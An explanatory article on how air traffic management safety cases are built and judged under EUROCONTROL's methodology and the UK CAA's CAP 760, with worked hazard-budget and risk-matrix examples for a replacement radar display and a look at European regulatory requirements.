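# Safety cases in aviation and air traffic management

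## What a safety case is and why air traffic management uses them

A safety case is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a system or service is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. British operators write them for offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants as well as for aviation. In air traffic management, they are usually written by air navigation service providers, organisations that provide air traffic control or related services. A provider's safety case may cover an existing service or a change to it, such as a new runway layout, a smaller minimum distance between aircraft, or new equipment. In this field, "system" includes people and procedures as well as machines.

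Two guides explain how to write a safety case. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic management across Europe, published its *Safety Case Development Manual* in 2006. *CAP 760* (2010), from the UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, explains to aerodromes and air traffic service providers how to find hazards, assess risks and write safety cases.

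A safety case presents the results of a safety assessment so that a reader can follow why the change or service should be safe. The assessment itself is the work of finding hazards (conditions, events or circumstances that could lead to an accident) and judging the risk they carry. Makers of software for civil aircraft instead gain approval by showing that they have met a list of objectives in the standard DO-178C.

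### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a control centre wants to replace the screens on which its controllers see radar positions. The top-level claim might be that the centre's service will be acceptably safe with the new display. To make this claim testable, the centre must first state its safety criteria, which define "acceptably safe" in this case. It might decide that the risk of an accident must be no higher than with the old screens. It then breaks the claim into smaller ones: the display shows every aircraft that the radar detects, in the right place and without undue delay; controllers can tell at once when the picture has frozen; they have learnt the new symbols; they can keep aircraft apart if the display fails; and the changeover itself puts no traffic at risk.

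The argument is the reasoning that connects these smaller claims to the large one and to the evidence. The evidence consists of test records, simulator sessions, training results and perhaps a trial of the fallback procedure.

The two guides use the word "argument" differently. The UK Civil Aviation Authority defines an argument as a statement that justifies a claim and points to the evidence for it. EUROCONTROL calls only the top-level statement a "Claim" and labels the lower-level claims "Arguments", so a box marked "Argument" in its diagrams usually contains what other writers would call a sub-claim.

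EUROCONTROL requires each of these statements to be one that can only be true or false, and the statements at each level must together be enough to establish the one above. The list for the new display would be incomplete if it left out maintenance, because a technician who restarts a screen in a busy hour could undo everything the other claims establish. Reviewers therefore have to look for missing claims as well as false ones. EUROCONTROL also rules out negative or inconclusive statements because a lack of evidence of risk does not show that risk is absent, so the centre cannot argue that the display is safe because nobody has complained about it yet.

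A well-reasoned safety case still fails if its evidence is weak. EUROCONTROL says it is common but bad practice to state a claim and then refer the reader to a mass of documents; the author should summarise why those documents prove the claim. The evidence must relate to the right configuration, so results from an earlier version of the display's software need further justification. Expert opinion is acceptable only where objective evidence is unavailable, and the author must then show the experts' credentials. The case must also include and fully explain any evidence against its claims.

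### Direct and backing evidence

Direct evidence concerns the product itself, while backing evidence shows that the direct evidence can be trusted. In an example from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, a test result showing that a safety-critical parameter is within tolerance is direct evidence, and the fact that a qualified test engineer ran the test with certified equipment is backing evidence. For the new display, the direct evidence might be the measured delay between radar and screen, and the backing evidence might be the timing equipment's calibration certificate and the tester's qualifications.

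Direct evidence can be hard to distinguish from backing evidence. EUROCONTROL's test is whether a reader could establish the point by inspecting the output alone. For example, safety objectives are limits on how often given hazards may occur. A reader can trace them back to the safety criteria by cross-reference, so their traceability is direct evidence. The objectives don't show whether a team with the right expertise wrote them, so the team's expertise is backing evidence.

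A safety case that relies on a product's past use needs both direct and backing evidence. If the same display has been used for five years at another centre, its failure records are direct evidence, but they are weak evidence without backing evidence that the two centres work in similar conditions and that the other centre recorded faults reliably.

Backing evidence cannot replace direct evidence, because competent engineers who follow a sound process can still build a display that drops aircraft from the screen. This matters whenever a provider cites compliance with a standard, since EUROCONTROL treats compliance with development process standards as backing evidence. It normally treats compliance with its own regulatory requirements the same way, because they also mostly concern processes.

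### Drawing the argument

A long argument is hard to follow in prose, so many authors draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed. In the notation's usual form, rectangles hold claims, and arrows lead down from each claim to the claims that support it. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how the author has split a claim, for example by equipment, people and procedures. Circles at the bottom hold references to the evidence. Boxes with rounded ends give context, such as the airspace that the centre controls, and ovals hold assumptions (marked A) and justifications (marked J).

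EUROCONTROL uses an adapted version of the notation with an extra symbol for criteria. Strategies and context help the reader, but the logical argument consists only of the claims and the evidence beneath them. Every branch has to end in evidence, so a reviewer can quickly spot an unsupported claim. The reviewer still has to open the document named in the circle to judge whether the evidence is any good.

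### Piper Alpha and the purpose of a safety case

In 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, wrote that a safety case is primarily a means for a company "to assure itself that its operations are safe", and only secondarily a means of demonstrating this to a regulator. He thought the demonstration also met a legitimate expectation of the workforce and the public, and gave the regulator a sound basis for control. EUROCONTROL quotes the passage at the start of its explanation of what a safety case is for.

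EUROCONTROL reasons that safety regulation exists mainly to make sure that the people accountable for safety do their job, so a safety case that properly assures those people should also satisfy the regulator. A case that satisfies the regulator is much less certain to assure the people accountable. A provider that writes only to obtain approval has a motive to leave out its doubts, and the regulator, who knows the operation less well, may not notice what is missing. The provider also remains responsible after approval. The UK Civil Aviation Authority pointed out in 2010 that national authorities oversee changes to air traffic services but are not ultimately responsible for the adequacy of a provider's risk assessment.

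### The duty to assess changes

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sets the worldwide minimum requirements in Annex 11 to its founding convention. EUROCONTROL's *Consistency Between ESARR 4 and ICAO Standards and Recommended Practices* (2005) quotes the provision as it then stood. A provider could make a significant safety-related change to the air traffic control system only after a safety assessment had shown that safety would be acceptable and users had been consulted. Annex 11 did not define "significant". If the nature of the change meant that the acceptable level of safety could not be expressed in numbers, the assessment could rely on operational judgement.

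European states went further with EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), the regulatory requirement known as ESARR 4. It was a response to growing automation and complexity, and to more interaction between air traffic systems across borders. ESARR 4 required providers to assess every change to the parts of the system they managed, covering equipment, procedures and people from first planning to decommissioning. A companion requirement applied to changes to a provider's own organisation. In its *Explanatory Material on ESARR 4 Requirements* (2005), EUROCONTROL said it did not expect an extensive study of every minor software patch, but added that only a safety assessment can show that a patch is minor.

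ESARR 4 also sets a maximum tolerable probability of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, which is about one accident in 65 million flight hours or 43 million flights. The figure is easy to misread because it counts only accidents to commercial air transport aircraft to which air traffic management contributed directly. A contribution is direct when at least one air traffic management event lies in the causal chain and the accident would not have happened without it. The figure therefore excludes an engine fire that no controller could have influenced, and a collision between two private aircraft. Accidents count even if nobody dies, provided they cause a serious injury or major structural damage. In a footnote to CAP 760, the UK Civil Aviation Authority left out the restrictions to commercial aircraft and direct contributions, and described the figure as the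 tolerable level of accidents in European controlled airspace.

The target applies to air traffic management as a whole, across Europe or within one country, so a provider cannot use it as the limit for a single hazard. If each of a hundred hazards caused accidents at a rate of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, the total would be 1.55 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the target. Somebody first has to divide the target among the parts of the system, and ESARR 4 did not specify how. It also left the targets for less serious incidents blank until EUROCONTROL and the states had collected enough data.

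Such a small number partly explains why air traffic management relies on written argument. No centre can run a new display for 65 million flight hours to find out whether it is safe enough. EUROCONTROL responded in part by deriving limits for lower-level failures, which happen often enough to measure in a reasonable time. For people, procedures and software, it accepted that a provider may be unable to prove compliance by calculation, and it allowed good working practice and professional judgement to count alongside statistics. When a demonstration mixes failure rates with training records and expert opinion, the provider has to explain in the safety case how they together support its conclusion.

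### Whether the law requires a safety case

The two guides appear to contradict each other on whether safety cases are required. EUROCONTROL stated in its manual that its regulatory requirements did not explicitly oblige providers to produce safety cases. It had adopted them for its own programmes because experience had shown they were effective. But the UK Civil Aviation Authority wrote in the revision history of CAP 760 that international and European standards had come to require "the production of Safety Cases".

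The text of ESARR 4 resolves most of the conflict. A provider had to document the results, rationale and evidence of its assessment so as to establish "correct and complete arguments" that the part in question, and the whole air traffic management system, were and would remain tolerably safe. A document that does this has the content of a safety case, but ESARR 4 did not prescribe the name or the format. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that ESARR 4 gave no guidance on organising the documentation, and listed options ranging from a single case for the whole system of a small country to a separate case for each change. The UK Civil Aviation Authority was more careful in the introduction to CAP 760 than in the revision history. In the introduction, it wrote that the rules require risk assessment and mitigation, and that providers "typically" use a safety case to document the result.

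European Union law similarly required review of an argument, whatever the provider called the document containing it. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1315/2007* (2007), since repealed, required a national authority to review the "safety arguments" for a change if the potential effects of its hazards fell into either of the two most severe classes, or if the change needed new aviation standards.

Since January 2020 the main text has been the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017). Under point ATS.OR.205, an air traffic services provider must assess the safety of a change to its functional system, the combination of procedures, people and equipment it uses to deliver its service. It must also provide a complete, documented and valid argument that gives sufficient confidence that its safety criteria are sound and that the changed system will meet them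 and continue to meet them. In ESARR 4 this duty to argue appeared in a clause about documentation. It is now a central part of the obligation, although the label "safety case" remains optional.

The newer regime differs from ESARR 4 in other ways that affect anyone using the older guides. Providers must notify the authority of all changes to the functional system, including those that do not affect safety. They no longer have to use a prescribed severity scheme, but they still need one of their own for the risk analysis. Safety criteria for the change replace mandatory safety objectives for each hazard. An organisation that supplies only a supporting service, such as radar data, prepares a safety support assessment to show that the service will behave as specified. The air traffic services provider works out what that behaviour means for aircraft.

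*Annex IV to ED Decision 2017/001/R* (2017), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), contains acceptable means of compliance with ATS.OR.205, along with guidance. EASA has also published an example of an overarching safety argument for a change that affects several providers.

The United Kingdom kept Regulation 2017/373 in its domestic law when it left the EU, and the official British text of June 2024 had no outstanding amendments. The UK and the EU can now amend their versions separately, so a provider that works under both must follow two texts. British regulators have also kept the older name, "safety case". The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* gives authorities a systematic way to examine the argument for a change and each document that supports it. For providers who still work from CAP 760, the Authority warned in 2010 that they must establish what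 the source legislation requires, and that following the guidance does not excuse them from complying with the law.

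## Building a safety case by Eurocontrol's method

EUROCONTROL divides the work between two documents. The *Air Navigation System Safety Assessment Methodology* (2006), known as SAM, explains how to find hazards, set limits on them and check that the finished system meets those limits. The *Safety Case Development Manual* explains how to argue from the results of that analysis. It doesn't cover how to find hazards, so a provider needs SAM or an equivalent before the manual is of much use.

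SAM began as an adaptation of guidelines for certifying systems on board civil aircraft. EUROCONTROL extended them to people and procedures, and to the whole life of a system from planning to decommissioning. It left out changes to a provider's own organisation, along with goals such as capacity and efficiency.

### Unit and project safety cases

A unit safety case covers an ongoing service, such as the daily work of one control centre. It combines a prediction that the service is safe with audits, surveys and monitoring results that show it has been safe so far. It must also show that the centre has processes for managing future changes.

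A project safety case covers a substantial change. It normally considers only the risks that the change creates or alters, so it has to assume that the service was at least tolerably safe beforehand, or use evidence of this from the unit safety case. Once the change is established, the centre updates the unit safety case with the results. EUROCONTROL warns that a unit safety case is not merely a collection of project safety cases. Those might all omit a hazard that existed before any of the projects.

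EUROCONTROL often develops a concept that national providers then put into practice. It uses a preliminary safety case to show only that the concept is safe in principle. The providers receive safety requirements and guidance on meeting them, and must check the original assumptions against their own airspace.

A centre makes too many small changes to assess each one formally. *Air Navigation System Safety Assessment Methodology* (2011), a guide from Kosovo's civil aviation authority (CAAK), suggests a simple search for hazards to decide whether a change needs the full method. It also warns that when better equipment replaces unreliable equipment, a failure may have more serious effects than before, because controllers may have changed how they work to use the new functions.

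### The three stages of SAM

In the first stage, functional hazard assessment (FHA), the team works out how safe the system needs to be. It starts from a description of the system's functions and of the airspace and traffic around it. For the new radar display discussed earlier, the team would consider what happens if the screen goes blank, freezes or drops a single aircraft. The guidance listed in the *SAM Toolkit* on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, adds brainstorming sessions to this function-by-function search. The team then rates the severity of each hazard's effects from 1 (worst) to 5 and sets a safety objective, which is the highest acceptable frequency for the hazard. It also records its assumptions and any safeguards outside the system that it relies on, such as collision-avoidance equipment on aircraft.

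The typical failure at this stage is to overlook a hazard. No later calculation can correct the omission, and EUROCONTROL notes that safety requirements that satisfy the criteria aren't enough if the hazard assessment they are based on was incomplete.

The second stage, preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA), starts with the hazards, the safety objectives and a proposed design. According to CAAK's *SAM* (2015), which reproduces EUROCONTROL's text, its purpose is to find out whether the design can reasonably be expected to achieve the objectives. The team traces the causes of each hazard and divides the safety objective into safety requirements for particular people, procedures and equipment. It also gives each element an assurance level, which determines how rigorous the evidence for it must be.

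Requirements can meet the safety objectives in a calculation and still be wrong. Two screens are poor backups for each other if they share a power supply, and a requirement that a controller notice a missing aircraft within seconds may be more than a busy controller can meet. If the team finds that no practicable design achieves the objectives, it has to return to the FHA. This is difficult once the equipment has been ordered, which is a good reason to run the assessment alongside the design.

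In the third stage, system safety assessment (SSA), the team collects evidence for the safety case that the system as built meets its safety requirements and objectives, and that the earlier assumptions were correct. The stage continues through the changeover and into operation and maintenance. A common mistake is to treat approval as the end of the assessment. Most of the earlier work is prediction, and EUROCONTROL advises providers to review the project safety case if operational experience differs significantly from it.

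### Choosing the safety criteria

An absolute criterion is a fixed target, usually a number, such as a share of the ESARR 4 target. A relative criterion compares the risk with an existing or earlier level, as in the display example. A reductive criterion requires the provider to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable.

EUROCONTROL generally prefers absolute criteria because they don't depend on proof that the past was safe. But they can be hard to apply to a project, because there may be no target for the airspace, or no sensible way to decide what share of the target to allocate to one display. A relative criterion avoids these problems but needs a well-defined baseline and some reason to believe that the baseline was safe. The two kinds of criteria are related, since EUROCONTROL describes the absolute figures in ESARR 4 as a quantified version of an older policy that risk must not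 increase.

The reductive criterion is rarely enough on its own, because a provider could do everything practicable to reduce risk and still leave it higher than before. Most safety cases therefore combine it with one of the other criteria. CAAK also distinguishes "tolerable" risk, which meets the regulator's target, from "acceptable" risk, which meets the provider's own stricter target.

### A worked hazard budget

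The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the hazard is that an aircraft vanishes from the controller's screen without warning, and that the provider gives this hazard 1% of the ESARR 4 target, or 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ accidents per flight hour. The team judges that the hazard leads to an accident once in 10,000 occurrences. Usually the controller notices the gap, or no other aircraft is near. The safety objective is then:

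1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 1.55 × 10⁻⁶ occurrences per flight hour

This limit is about one occurrence in 645,000 flight hours. During the PSSA, the team finds two causes, each enough to produce the hazard: the display software discards a valid radar report, or the network loses it. The team allows the software 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ failures of this kind per flight hour and the network 0.5 × 10⁻⁶, for a total of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, just inside the limit.

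Suppose the hazard actually leads to an accident once in 1,000 occurrences. The limit falls to 1.55 × 10⁻⁷. The software and the network still meet their requirements, but together they cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour, almost ten times the hazard's share. No test of either component would reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in a judgement about controllers, pilots and traffic. The PSSA therefore includes a check on how sensitive the safety requirements are to the assumptions behind them.

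### Risk tables and the ESARR 4 assessment

Many providers take their limits from a risk classification scheme, a table that pairs each level of severity with a tolerable frequency. EUROCONTROL reports that people misuse these tables when they don't understand how the figures were derived. Users need to know which level of the system the figures apply to, whether the underlying data are still valid, what sort of airspace and traffic the figures describe, and how the risks of separate hazards add up. EUROCONTROL expects fewer difficulties in an organisation that has one well-founded scheme for all its operations.

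SAM's guidance on these schemes proved contentious. In its *Assessment of the EATM ‘Air Navigation System Safety Assessment Methodology’* (2009), EUROCONTROL's Safety Regulation Commission, which had written ESARR 4, examined whether a provider could comply with ESARR 4 by using SAM. The Commission concluded that the method and its main guidance did meet ESARR 4. It did not fully endorse a worked example of safety targets for navigation, because it had not verified the assumptions and data. The example also counted only fatal accidents, a narrower scope than ESARR 4's.

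The Commission found more detail on the FHA than on the two later stages, although it had not assessed much of the guidance for those stages. It also found less material on people than on procedures and equipment. It warned that providers who shortened SAM to suit a project might remove steps that ESARR 4 required.

The guidance on risk classification was a separate document, ED-125, from the European standards body EUROCAE. The Commission postponed its final position on ED-125 until EUROCAE had approved the document. It also printed a long objection from the UK's Safety Regulation Group, which denied that ED-125 complied with ESARR 4. The formal statement of compliance doesn't mention this dispute, although the guidance it covered included an earlier version of ED-125. CAAK was more cautious, describing SAM as an accepted means of meeting "a substantial portion" of ESARR 4.

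The British regulators complained mainly that ED-125 underestimated total risk. Its simpler models considered only the effect that determined a hazard's safety objective. ED-125 also seemed to assume that a hazard had only one effect in each severity class. In the worked example, if the vanished aircraft also flies into high ground once in 20,000 occurrences, the combined chance of an accident is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The limit then falls to about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, and the design, at 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, no longer meets it.

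The regulators also objected to an assumption that a provider has about 125 hazards. With equal shares, each hazard would get 0.8% of the provider's budget. They thought 125 might suit a small airport but was a gross underestimate for Heathrow, where each share would have to be much smaller. They also thought a provider making a change needed guidance on how much of the budget to give the change, and ED-125 offered none.

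ED-125 contained four models of varying complexity. The regulators argued that the simpler models should have given more cautious results to make up for their inaccuracy, but did not. An inexperienced provider might choose the easiest model and build a system that was less safe than its figures suggested. The EUROCONTROL assessment panel expected the methods to change further as providers gained experience, but later changes would not much help a provider choosing a model in 2009.

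### The model argument

The results of the analysis go into an argument that follows the life of the change. In EUROCONTROL's model, four claims support the top-level claim that the change will be acceptably safe in operational service.

1. The concept is safe in principle. The evidence comes from the FHA and PSSA, and shows that the safety requirements would be sufficient if the provider met them all.
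2. The implementation is safe. The provider shows that the detailed design, and then the real system, meet the requirements. For airspace, procedures and training, most of the evidence comes from the design; equipment needs substantial testing as well.
3. The migration will be safe. The provider needs a plan for the switchover, an analysis of its hazards and a way back to a safe state. Because the period of risk is short, EUROCONTROL applies only the reductive criterion here.
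4. The operation will be shown to be safe. The provider will compare the frequency of incidents with indicators chosen in advance, investigate reported incidents and correct their causes.

The fourth claim is weaker than it first appears, because the changed service has no operating record at the time of approval. The provider can only show that it has suitable arrangements for monitoring. The safety case has to record later whether the service turns out to be safe.

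Under EUROCONTROL's rules for breaking down these claims, each claim must be either true or false, and the supporting claims must together be sufficient to establish the higher claim. The author must also leave out anything unnecessary, explain any breakdown that isn't obvious, and look for a counter-argument that would defeat the higher claim even if all the supporting claims were true. For the new display, one such counter-argument might be that evening sunlight makes the screens unreadable.

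EUROCONTROL suggests a "cover-up" check to find claims that don't belong. The reviewer covers one claim in the diagram and considers whether the others at that level still establish the claim above. For example, "every controller passed the test on the new symbols" might appear beside "controllers have learnt the new symbols". The reviewer can cover the test result without losing anything at that level, because it supports the claim about learning and belongs underneath it. A claim that the screens use less electricity supports nothing in the safety argument and can be removed. The check is quick, but it doesn't find missing claims, because the reviewer can only cover claims already in the diagram.

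### Uncertain evidence

A claim may be either true or false, but the evidence can leave doubt about which. EUROCONTROL deals with this mainly by asking for evidence that shows the claim is true "beyond all reasonable doubt". It also requires authors to summarise why their documents prove a claim, so that they don't simply pile up test reports. Neither rule helps them express how much doubt remains.

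Small doubts add up. If a claim needs ten supporting claims to be true, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. A diagram in which every branch ends in evidence looks the same whether each supporting claim has a 95% or a 99.9% chance of being true.

The method has some ways of handling doubt. Authors must list their assumptions, unresolved safety issues and any limits on how the system may be used, and the conclusion is subject to all of them. Backing evidence gives reasons to trust the test results. ED-125 also allowed a provider to tighten its targets by an "ambition factor". The British regulators thought this was really a lack-of-confidence factor, and complained that the guidance made its size look arbitrary. None of these measures combines the doubts about individual claims into an overall level of confidence, so whoever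 approves the safety case must judge that level.

### Systems that are reliably unsafe

An analysis that considers only failures can miss dangers in a system that works exactly as designed. For example, a collision warning that never breaks down but always sounds two seconds before impact would pass every reliability test, yet come too late to prevent the collision. EUROCONTROL calls such systems "reliably unsafe" and blames a popular misconception that safety depends mainly on integrity, meaning freedom from failure.

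The objection is especially strong in air traffic management, which exists to reduce a risk that aircraft would face anyway. A provider first has to show how much its service reduces that risk when everything works, which SAM calls the success approach. The failure approach then covers the increase in risk when something breaks. The reduction has to be substantially greater than the increase. In the model argument, authors therefore specify what the system must do, how well it must do it, and how rarely it may fail.

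The idea took time to become established. SAM's guidance already named both approaches, but Fowler's (2008) slides for a training workshop, *Safety Assurance in the Safety Lifecycle*, still presented the success approach as part of a "broader approach" that would extend the scope of all three stages. For the collision warning, this would mean setting a minimum warning time during the FHA and testing it during the SSA.

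### Free route airspace

In free route airspace, operators can plan a route between defined points without following a fixed network of airways. *EUROCONTROL FRA Safety Case Approach* (Krastev, 2023) shows how to build a safety case for introducing it. The top-level claim is that free route operations in a given region will be safe. Seven claims support it, covering airspace design, procedures, staff, technical systems, assessment of the risks from the change, the transition and continuing operation. This structure is the manual's model with the first two claims rearranged by subject, which makes it easier to assign each branch to the department that knows about it. The diagrams end in 53 numbered items of evidence.

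The criteria are relative. The number of losses of separation (cases in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow), the number of airspace infringements and controllers' workload must not increase. Krastev explicitly assumes that the current level of safety is acceptable. These criteria are practical because a centre can measure them, but they measure accident risk only indirectly. Incident counts also depend on traffic, so they might stay level in a quiet year even if each flight became more dangerous.

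The hazard analysis concentrates on what differs from the old fixed routes. One hazard is that an aircraft does not follow its planned or assigned path, which is harder for a controller to recognise without the familiar line of a fixed airway to check against. Krastev therefore derives safety requirements for a graphical display of the planned path and for alerts when the aircraft departs from it. Pilots also need a published procedure for avoiding active military or other reserved areas.

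The approach still considers only the worst credible effect of each hazard, one of the shortcuts the British regulators had objected to. Because the criteria are relative, the provider need not add up accident probabilities, so the original objection about totals has less force. But a change that made a hazard's milder effects more common without altering its worst effect could still go unnoticed.

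Krastev bases the safety case on Regulation 2017/373 and quotes EASA's acceptable means of compliance, the agency's standard route, under which a provider should document its assurance in a safety case.

### What is in use now

Krastev cited SAM version 2.1 and version 2.2 of the manual, although the linked manual appears to be edition 2.1, from October 2006. The basic method has changed little in almost twenty years. SKYbrary's *Safety Case* (2025) still defines a safety case in the manual's words, and SKYbrary describes SAM as "still relevant" despite regulatory changes. Some parts are obsolete, since the standard ED-153 replaced SAM's software recommendations in 2009, and SKYbrary keeps the old texts only for information.

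SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, later developed the Safety Reference Material, a method that also combines the success and failure approaches. ASCOS, a European research project on aviation certification, drew on earlier work by SESAR and EUROCONTROL for a method meant to cover changes as different as new aircraft equipment and a new way of handling arrivals at an airport.

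## Writing and judging a safety case under UK CAA guidance

CAP 760, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification, Risk Assessment* (2010), sets out seven steps that cover both hazard analysis and the safety argument. The Authority took the steps from a draft ICAO manual. The team describes the system, identifies its hazards, rates how severe their consequences would be, rates how likely those consequences are, evaluates the risk, sets safety requirements, and argues that the system meets them. On a large project, the team repeats the steps several times, in more detail as the design develops. Providers may use another method if the safety case still contains adequate argument and evidence.

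### Describing the system and finding hazards

For the replacement radar display, the team would first describe what the display does, which systems it exchanges data with, and the traffic, weather and staffing in which controllers will use it. The description would also cover existing fallback procedures and the switch from the old screens. The team will look for hazards only within the boundaries of this description, so if it leaves out the network that carries the radar data, the team might never consider what happens when the network delivers old data.

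The team then opens a hazard log. To find hazards, it can search past incident reports, hold a brainstorming session, or work through the system systematically, for example by considering how each component might fail. The UK Civil Aviation Authority advises brainstorming before the systematic search, because people who have already studied the design in detail tend to be less open. It suggests no more than six participants, including controllers and pilots who are new to the project, and a ban on criticising ideas. The team must also consider different configurations, such as a night shift with fewer controllers.

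Each consequence of concern gets its own entry in the log, because the worst consequence does not always carry the greatest risk. An event tree helps to trace the consequences of an event by branching at each safeguard, which either works or fails. The UK Civil Aviation Authority gives the example of a radar display that shows an aircraft in the wrong position. The probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 0.1, and the probability of a mid-air collision is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so one position error in 400,000 ends in a collision. About one in 44,000 ends in a severe near miss, one in 400 in a possible loss of separation, and one in 130 in a controller losing an accurate picture of the traffic. The other 99% have no significant effect.

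### Rating severity and likelihood

CAP 760 contains an example scheme with five severity classes. An accident involves death, serious injury, major damage to an aircraft or the loss of major aerodrome facilities. In a serious incident, an accident nearly happens and no safeguards remain. In a major incident, very few safeguards remain, but existing emergency procedures can still control the outcome. Several safeguards remain in a significant incident. The lowest class is for events with no immediate effect on safety.

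The team combines severity with likelihood in this matrix, where the rates are per hour:

| Severity | Extremely improbable (below 10⁻⁹) | Extremely remote (10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷) | Remote (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵) | Reasonably probable (10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³) | Frequent (10⁻³ to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Review | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious incident | Acceptable | Review | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
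| Major incident | Acceptable | Acceptable | Review | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Significant incident | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Review | Unacceptable |
| No immediate effect | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Review |

Each step down in severity allows an event to happen 100 times as often, so the choice of class matters. But the definitions of serious and major incidents overlap, because both include near collisions.

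The likelihood bands also have descriptions in words, which don't always match the numbers. A "reasonably probable" event is described as one that may occur once in the system's whole life, but at the top of that band, 10⁻³ per hour, it would happen about every 40 days. Two teams could therefore put the same hazard in different cells if one used the words and the other the numbers.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority loosely based the matrix on the ESARR 4 target, but that target is expressed per flight hour. The calendar equivalents in CAP 760, such as once in 10 years for 10⁻⁵ per hour, imply clock hours. A centre that handles 50 aircraft at once accumulates 50 flight hours in each clock hour, so its staff would have to convert the figures before comparing them. Providers may devise their own matrix if they justify its figures to the Authority.

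### Acceptable, review and unacceptable risks

An acceptable risk meets the safety objective, although the Authority recommends reducing it further where practicable. If a risk is classed as "review", the provider must try to make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under CAP 760, a risk is ALARP when reducing it further, or assessing a possible reduction, would cost more than the risk is likely to cost. A provider may accept a risk that remains under "review" only if it understands the risk and the person ultimately accountable for safety endorses it. An unacceptable risk may need major mitigation or a redesign. If the provider cannot accept the remaining risk, it must abandon the project or revise its aims.

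Accidents are never in the acceptable region, however rare. Any hazard that could cause one therefore needs ALARP work and a senior manager's endorsement. This is hard to reconcile with the Authority's stated objective of getting all risks into the acceptable cells, because no accident risk can reach them.

Suppose the new display puts an aircraft in the wrong position once every 1,000 hours, and the proportions from the event tree apply. With one reasonable choice of severity classes, the results are:

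| Consequence | Rate per hour | Severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-air collision | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Accident | Unacceptable |
| Severe near miss | 2.25 × 10⁻⁸ | Serious incident | Review |
| Possible loss of separation | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Major incident | Review |
| Controller loses the traffic picture | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Significant incident | Acceptable |

If the provider cut position errors to one in 10,000 hours, the collision rate would fall to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and move from "unacceptable" to "review".

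### Adding hazards together

The UK Civil Aviation Authority tells teams to add the rates of hazards that share a consequence and to place the total in the matrix, because hazards that are acceptable alone may not be acceptable together. For example, if fifty hazards each lead to a major incident at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, each is acceptable alone, but the total of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour falls under "review".

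Teams that have only verbal estimates cannot add them up, so the Authority lets them assume that it takes more than 50 hazards in one band to move the total into the next. This is usually too generous. Eleven hazards at 10⁻⁸ per hour each, the middle of the "extremely remote" band on a logarithmic scale, total 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is already in the next band. At 5 × 10⁻⁸ each, three are enough. The assumption holds only if the hazards average no more than 2 × 10⁻⁹, near the bottom of the band.

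A team that applied the rule to the fifty hazards above would wrongly call their total acceptable. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the paragraph before it in CAP 760, where the Authority uses fifty "extremely remote" hazards as an example of a total that may fall outside the acceptable region. A cautious team could instead assume that every hazard is at the top of its band, in which case two hazards are enough to put the total in the next band.

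### The warning in the 2010 foreword

The UK Civil Aviation Authority warned in a foreword it added to CAP 760 in 2010 that the guide relates to ESARR 4, not to the Single European Sky Common Requirements, which were published about three weeks before the guide. Users must aim to minimise the likelihood of all accidents that could result from a change, rather than manage the severity and rate of a particular hazard.

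The warning affects how a team uses the matrix. Suppose a misplaced aircraft, a vanished aircraft and a frozen picture each cause collisions at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Each hazard alone falls under "review", but together they cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour, which is unacceptable. CAP 760 is inconsistent about whether to add hazards with the same consequence or all those with the same severity. The foreword's aim covers accidents of every kind, so the team must count flights into high ground as well as collisions.

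For some changes, the Authority allowed an assessment based only on hazards, such as a simple one-for-one replacement of equipment that creates no new hazards and makes no existing hazard more frequent. But it cautioned that even simple equipment changes may introduce new behaviour. A display with new symbols and alerts would be unlikely to qualify.

### Setting requirements and arguing that the system meets them

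To reduce the collision rate, the provider might add a check that compares each displayed position with a second radar and removes nine in ten errors. The nine-in-ten figure becomes a safety requirement that the system must meet before it enters service. The team must also consider whether the check creates new hazards. If it raises many false alarms, controllers may start to ignore it, and the team must go back to the earlier steps.

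Other safety requirements come from regulations and standards. Suppliers often hold the evidence that their equipment meets these requirements, so the UK Civil Aviation Authority advises providers to assess the risks and specify the evidence they need before signing a contract. The provider must then make sure the supplier's evidence is good enough.

CAP 760 illustrates the final argument with a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim is that a radar system shows positions accurately enough for controllers to keep aircraft three nautical miles apart. Supporting claims cover errors in measuring direction and distance, transmitting data, and displaying it. The analyst combines these errors into a probability distribution, places two such distributions three nautical miles apart, and calculates the collision probability from their overlap. The diagram lists the tolerable probability,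 7 × 10⁻⁷, as an assumption and cites another CAA document to justify it.

Both theory and measurements support the radar claims, but only theory supports the claims about transmission and the display. A reviewer could reasonably ask for measurements to support those claims too.

### High, medium and low confidence

Under an appendix to CAP 760, the amount of evidence needed for each safety requirement depends on the requirement's importance. The team considers what would happen without the requirement and looks up that outcome in the matrix. If the outcome is "unacceptable", the requirement needs high-confidence evidence. "Review" calls for medium confidence and "acceptable" for low. Without the position check, the collision rate would return to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is unacceptable, so the check needs high-confidence evidence.

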